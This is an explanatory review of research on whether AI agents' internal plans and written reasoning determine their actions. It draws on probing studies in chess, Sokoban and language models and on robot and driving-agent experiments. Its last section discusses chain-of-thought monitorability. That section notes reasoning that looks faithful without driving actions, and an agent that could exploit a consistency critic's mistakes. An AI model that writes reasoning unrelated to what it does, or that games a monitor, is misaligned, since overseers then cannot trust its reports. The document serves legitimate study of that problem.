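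The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles it solved. Cutting the connection between the third and first moves again made the correct first move less likely, so the look-ahead was favouring that move. Later layers then outweighed this effect. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check, while the correct line usually involved a sacrifice.

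Sandmann and colleagues argue that the later layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they edited the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same edit also solved about a third of a separate set of puzzles that no layer had originally solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bolder play, which suits chess puzzles in general, rather than from removing whatever had outweighed the plan.

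Decoding the plan in a forgotten puzzle would reveal a good reason for a move the network did not play, so explaining the move it actually played would also require knowing what outweighed that plan.

### Plans and values in language models

The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, and the chess network has 109 million. In 2026, researchers applied similar methods to language models with billions of parameters.

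Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, but in the other models they tested, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models did change the rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they took the rhyme from that word, even though the probe had also found it at the line break. The main comparison used only five pairs of couplets, so the 63% is a rough estimate.

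*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger models plan more, but they learn to plan on some tasks and not others, and they don't use a single mechanism for all of them. A method that finds the plan on one task may therefore miss it on another.

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models acting as agents. In one environment, the agent had to cross a 5 by 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells, and it often moved back and forth between the same cells. Luo and colleagues trained probes to identify which move would leave the shortest route to the goal, given what the agent had seen so far. Across three models, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, while the reverse happened in at most 1.8%.

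This difference arises partly because Luo and colleagues trained the probes on the correct answers for this environment, while the language models had no such training. The results still show that the models contained the information needed for a better move in a simple form.

Editing the models' activations along the probe's weights had weak and inconsistent effects on the action. Luo and colleagues then measured how the activations changed when they marked a cell as blocked instead of free, and based a different edit on those changes. The new edit worked more reliably, especially in later layers. On 100 test grids, it raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for the smallest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Part of the improvement may have come from the system also replacing any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the best valid move.

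## Reasoning in words before acting

Luo and colleagues needed probes to find out what information their language models contained about the next move. Many newer agents write their intermediate steps in ordinary sentences before acting, so anyone can read them.

Experiments that edit, remove or reward an agent's written reasoning have given mixed results on whether it determines the agent's action. One robot model depended heavily on its reasoning in one set of tasks and very little in others.

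### How an agent learns to write its steps

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs a robot's movements. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) traces written reasoning in these models to embodied chain-of-thought, a method by Zawalski and colleagues that trains a robot to reason step by step in text before it acts. When Zawalski and colleagues rewrote the text once per attempt, using human feedback, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The feedback reached the robot only through the text, so the robot must have used the text.

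DeepThinkVLA, a more recent model for robot arms, writes a few sentences about the objects, the arm's position and the next step. It then uses the image, the instruction and this text to calculate ten movements of seven numbers each. After the arm carries them out, the model writes new text.

Foutter and colleagues' driving agent writes a scene description, a justification and a coarse decision before it outputs a path of 24 points for the next six seconds. It first learns this by imitating recordings of human driving, with text supplied by Google's Gemini model. Gemini was given the car's actual path and instructed to explain the car's behaviour without mentioning that path.

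Gemini wrote each justification after the fact, so the text is useful to the agent because it contains clues about the path that the image may lack. But the human driver may have had different reasons, and the agent learns to write reasons that fit a choice, whether or not they led to it.

### What a reward for the action leaves open

After imitation, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the agent. A common reward for driving is based on the average distance between the predicted points $a_t$ and the points $a_t^\star$ on the human driver's path:

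$$r=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert a_t-a_t^\star\rVert_2$$

The written steps do not appear in this formula. They can affect the reward only by affecting the path.

Foutter and colleagues and Mendi and Bent both train with an algorithm called GRPO. The agent produces $G$ complete responses to the same situation, and the algorithm compares the reward of each response with the group's average:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

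(The full algorithm also rescales this difference.) Training makes everything in response $i$, including its text, more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative.

Suppose the agent in the two-enemy game writes one sentence before it acts. On a board where A is weaker and attacking A is the right action, it might produce four responses:

| Sentence | Action | Reward | $A_i$ |
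|---|---|---|---|
| A is weaker | attack A | 1 | +0.25 |
| A is weaker | attack A | 1 | +0.25 |
| B is weaker | attack A | 1 | +0.25 |
| B is weaker | attack B | 0 | −0.75 |

Training reinforces the third response as much as the first two, even though it contains a false sentence. Overall, training still discourages "B is weaker", because that sentence once came before the wrong action. If the agent attacked A whatever it wrote, all four rewards would be 1, every $A_i$ would be 0, and training would not correct the false sentence. Rewarding the action therefore affects the text only to the extent that the action already depends on it.

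Foutter and colleagues looked for this problem in Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. They compared versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version predicted the better path.

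The later version's sideways error fell most reliably when its reasoning also improved. But its paths often improved when both versions' texts described the scene incorrectly, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. When the two texts were similar, the error along the road fell by about the same amount whether or not they described the scene correctly. The earlier version did better in only one category, where the text had changed but was wrong in both versions.

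The 200 samples covered six categories, so some of these comparisons use few cases. Alpamayo's training probably rewarded more than the path. One of Foutter and colleagues' baselines rewards agreement with expert reasoning, and they took its prompt from the Alpamayo project.

Their own driving agent provides a cleaner test. When they rewarded only its path, the share of responses with no inconsistency rose from 27.7% to 43.4%, so the text did not simply get worse. Most of the improvement was in how often the path matched the written justification, which rose from 43.2% to 59.1% of cases. The share of cases where the scene description matched the image rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%, so the reward did little to stop the agent from describing things that were not there.

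### A critic that checks five pairs

To train the text directly, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio, a separate model that judges whether two parts of a response are consistent. Gemini first labelled 40,000 driving records, including the agent's own responses and records into which the researchers had introduced contradictions. Four people also labelled 100 of the records, and Gemini agreed with their majority verdict in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on which two parts were compared. The critic then learned to reproduce Gemini's labels, with a balanced accuracy between 78% and 94%.

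For each pair of parts $(u,v)$, the critic outputs a probability $c(u,v)$ that they are consistent. The agent's reward includes the sum of the logarithms:

$$r_{\text{faith}}=\sum_{(u,v)}\ln c(u,v)$$

If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.03, so the agent can't make up for one clear contradiction by being consistent elsewhere. The full reward is this sum plus the reward for the path and a reward for using the required format.

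The researchers trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. The table gives the percentage of consistent cases for each pair and the average path error in metres. "Expert match" is the baseline that rewards agreement with expert reasoning.

| | Imitation only | Path reward | Expert match | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
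| Scene description and justification | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and coarse decision | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Coarse decision and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five consistent | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Path error | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as improvements in faithfulness of 4% over the expert-match baseline and 18% over the path reward. These are percentage-point differences between a score of 61.4% and scores of 57.5% and 43.4%, respectively. On held-out scenes from the United States, the differences were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Path error was about 4% higher with the critic than with the path reward.

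Gemini generated the text that the agent imitated, labelled the critic's training data and judged the final responses. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect closer agreement with Gemini's tendencies. The check against human labels offers limited reassurance, because it used records from before the agent had trained against the critic and could have learned to exploit the critic's mistakes.

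One of the five checks may also be weaker than its name suggests. For the second pair, Gemini's judging instructions are to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so a scene description that is irrelevant to the justification could still pass.

Even a score of 100% would establish only consistency, since an agent that ignores its text can still write text that suits its path.

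### Adding a hazard to the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the agents responded to unusual dangers. They used an image generator to add one hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to each of 66 scenes. Gemini compared how each agent responded to the original and altered images. An agent got full overall marks only if its text and its path were both sensible responses to the hazard and agreed with each other.

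The agent trained with the critic got full marks in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. Both agents fell short of full marks in more than nine scenes out of ten. Foutter and colleagues treat the results as only a rough indication, because none of the agents had trained on generated images.

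The separate marks for text and path are more informative. For the agent trained with the critic, the path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8%), but the text correctly identified the hazard and stated a suitable response in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, therefore, the path was appropriate but the text was not. Some of these paths may have been appropriate by luck, but they are what one would expect if information about the hazard reached the path without passing through the text.

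The opposite failure also occurred in one scene with an added cyclist, where the agent trained only on its path wrote that it should slow down, then planned to go faster than before.

The researchers changed the image, so the hazard could have affected the text and the path separately. Testing whether the text produces the path requires changing the text while keeping the image the same.

### Changing the object a robot writes about

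Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA in a simulated kitchen where the robot can do ten tasks, such as turning on the stove. All ten tasks use the same scene, so the image doesn't reveal which one the robot should do. The researchers replaced object names in the instruction, the robot's reasoning, or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

They ran 600 attempts under each of four conditions:

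| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct | 59.3% |

In the last condition, the correct reasoning was what the robot would have written for the current image if it had received the correct instruction. This reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points over the third condition, with improvements on all ten tasks. Only the reasoning still named the right object, so the robot must have used it.

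The reasoning text was not the only influence, however. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the actual gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction may have continued to affect the movements directly, and the conflict between the two texts may have confused the robot. The study also had no condition with a wrong instruction and no reasoning, so it can't separate the benefit of supplying correct text from the benefit of removing wrong text.

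Incorrect reasoning could also mislead the robot even when its instruction was correct. In one attempt, the robot's reasoning mentioned the cream cheese box instead of the stove, and the robot picked up the box. Trinh and colleagues watched only five such attempts, all at one task. The robot succeeded in three and went for the object named in the altered reasoning in the other two.

The effect was much smaller when the scene gave more information about the task. In an earlier round of tests, replacing the object names in the reasoning reduced success by 19.3 points in the scene with ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other groups of tasks. In one of those groups, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only determines which of two identical bowls to use.

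Other robot models can rely on their reasoning even more. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment called TRAP, which paired each piece of reasoning with an instruction for a different task. GraspVLA performed the task described in its reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never performed the task in its instruction.

### More accurate text, unchanged success

A robot's actions can depend on the text it generates even if the robot doesn't act on most of its content. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether making an agent's reasoning more accurate also improved its behaviour. They trained a separate model to estimate, after each word or part of a word, how likely the finished reasoning was to be correct. When the estimate fell too low, they shifted the agent's choice among its ten most likely continuations towards more promising ones. They did not change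 the agent's own network.

With DeepThinkVLA, this raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of statements about what it should do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so it affected the robot's movements without improving them.

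The gripper's movements often did not match what the robot had written. When the unmodified robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its fingers moved in the right direction within the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases, moved in the wrong direction in 14.9%, and hardly moved in 76.1%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the gripper does not need to close while the arm is still approaching an object. The wrong movements are harder to justify. After the robot wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

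Karnik and colleagues also replaced or removed the text in 100 attempts. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. It also succeeded 91% of the time when they reversed the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release". None of the differences was statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed effects of up to about 10 percentage points. Gripper commands changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, but not in the direction the new text specified.

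These results seem to contradict those of Trinh and colleagues, who studied the same model. The choice of tasks partly explains the difference. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, replacing object names reduced success by about 8 points, and most of the drop came from the scene where only language identifies the goal. When Karnik and colleagues changed object names, success rose by 1 point, with a confidence interval from −5 to +7. This interval excludes a fall of 8 points, so differences in how the researchers edited the text or set up the scenes probably matter too.

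According to Karnik and colleagues' summary of the earlier study, DeepThinkVLA was sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms, the order of the steps or whether the text was coherent. The robot seems to use the text mainly to identify which object to handle, even though a person would read it as a sequence of steps that lead to a movement.

### A driving model that acts on its text

The same method gave a better result with Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but its reasoning mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with reasoning that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path had the car slow down. The smallest path error among six samples fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

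Steering the text raised the share of reasoning that an AI judge rated correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the steered text mentioned braking more than twice as often, and the total reduction in speed after those statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The driving model and the scenarios were the same with and without steering, so the change in behaviour must have come through the text.

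The share of difficult drives with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. Karnik and colleagues chose the difficult drives because the unsteered car had strayed far from the human driver's path in them, so any second attempt would probably follow that path more closely, even without better reasoning. Average path error also fell by about 5% over the full set, a statistically significant drop.

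### Speaking or staying silent

In Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak*, a language model, Qwen3-8B, decides when to speak in a group conversation, for example to correct a mistake, and when to stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the moments in the data. The model can reason in writing before it decides or answer immediately.

Reasoning reduced the model's rate of speaking when it should have stayed silent from 99% to 23.2%, but the model then missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two actions, rose from 0.096 to 0.536. A version trained to answer immediately scored higher, at 0.620, but produced no written reasoning. When the researchers made that version reason in writing, its score fell to 0.367.

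To find out when the reasoning model made its decision, Mendi and Bent trained probes on its internal numbers. They measured the probability that a probe would rank a random "speak" case above a random "silent" one, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Point in the reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0.66 |
| From 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| At the end | 0.98 |

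A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.63. The model's activations therefore contained little extra information about the decision until late in the reasoning. In the version trained to answer immediately, a probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything.

This pattern is consistent with the model deciding as it writes, but doesn't prove it. By the end, the text may already state the decision, so the probe could be detecting what the model just wrote. In longer conversations, the probes also found a modest early signal of the decision.

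Mendi and Bent therefore edited the reasoning as well. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points measures the effect of the reasoning's content.

Their extra reward for depending on the reasoning, which did not measurably improve faithfulness, took the form of a bonus for correct decisions:

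$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1+0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if finishing the reasoning leads to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise.

The gap between real reasoning and filler was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three training runs with the bonus, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions. None of the six trained models matched the untrained model's gap of 12.6 points, and results varied more from run to run than between the two rewards. Comparing only the second run of each type would have shown an 18-point advantage for the bonus.

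The content of the text did change. The reason the model gave for speaking matched the official label in 37.8% of cases before training with the bonus and 47.4% after. However, two human annotators agreed with each other on these reasons in only 38.3% of a sample, so the labels are too unreliable to give this increase much weight.

### Changing the text or changing the computation

People can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that its model's reasoning had become less monitorable. Training could in principle reverse such a decline, but a reward can make the reasoning look more faithful without making the model's actions depend on it.

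An agent trained with Foutter and colleagues' critic can raise its score by writing text that suits the path it was already going to take, by choosing a path that suits its text, or by learning to base its path on the text. The critic gives the same reward in each case. The largest improvement over the path reward, 17.5 points, was in how well the scene description matched the image, a measure that doesn't involve the path.

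Foutter and colleagues also tested a reward aimed more directly at dependence. It favoured an agent that was more confident in its path after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. The share of fully consistent responses was 43.9%, almost the same as with the path reward alone. The reward may still have increased dependence, because an agent can rely heavily on text that misdescribes the scene. A direct test would overwrite "keep the lane" with "turn right" in each trained agent's text, leave the image unchanged, and measure how often the path turns.

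Training a model to act on its reasoning does not guarantee that it will do so. Karnik and colleagues report that they tested a version of DeepThinkVLA that had received reinforcement learning intended to make its movements depend more on its reasoning, and that its gripper still moved against the stated intention more often than with it.

A reward for making an agent's actions depend on its written reasoning should at least compare how it acts with real reasoning and with filler, so that the agent can't earn the reward just by reacting to missing text. Mendi and Bent suggest rewards of this kind but have not tested them. Such a reward would also need a check on accuracy, because errors in the text do more harm when the agent depends on it more. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, replacing the object names in the reasoning lowered the robot's success rate by 20.8 points, even though its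 instruction was correct.
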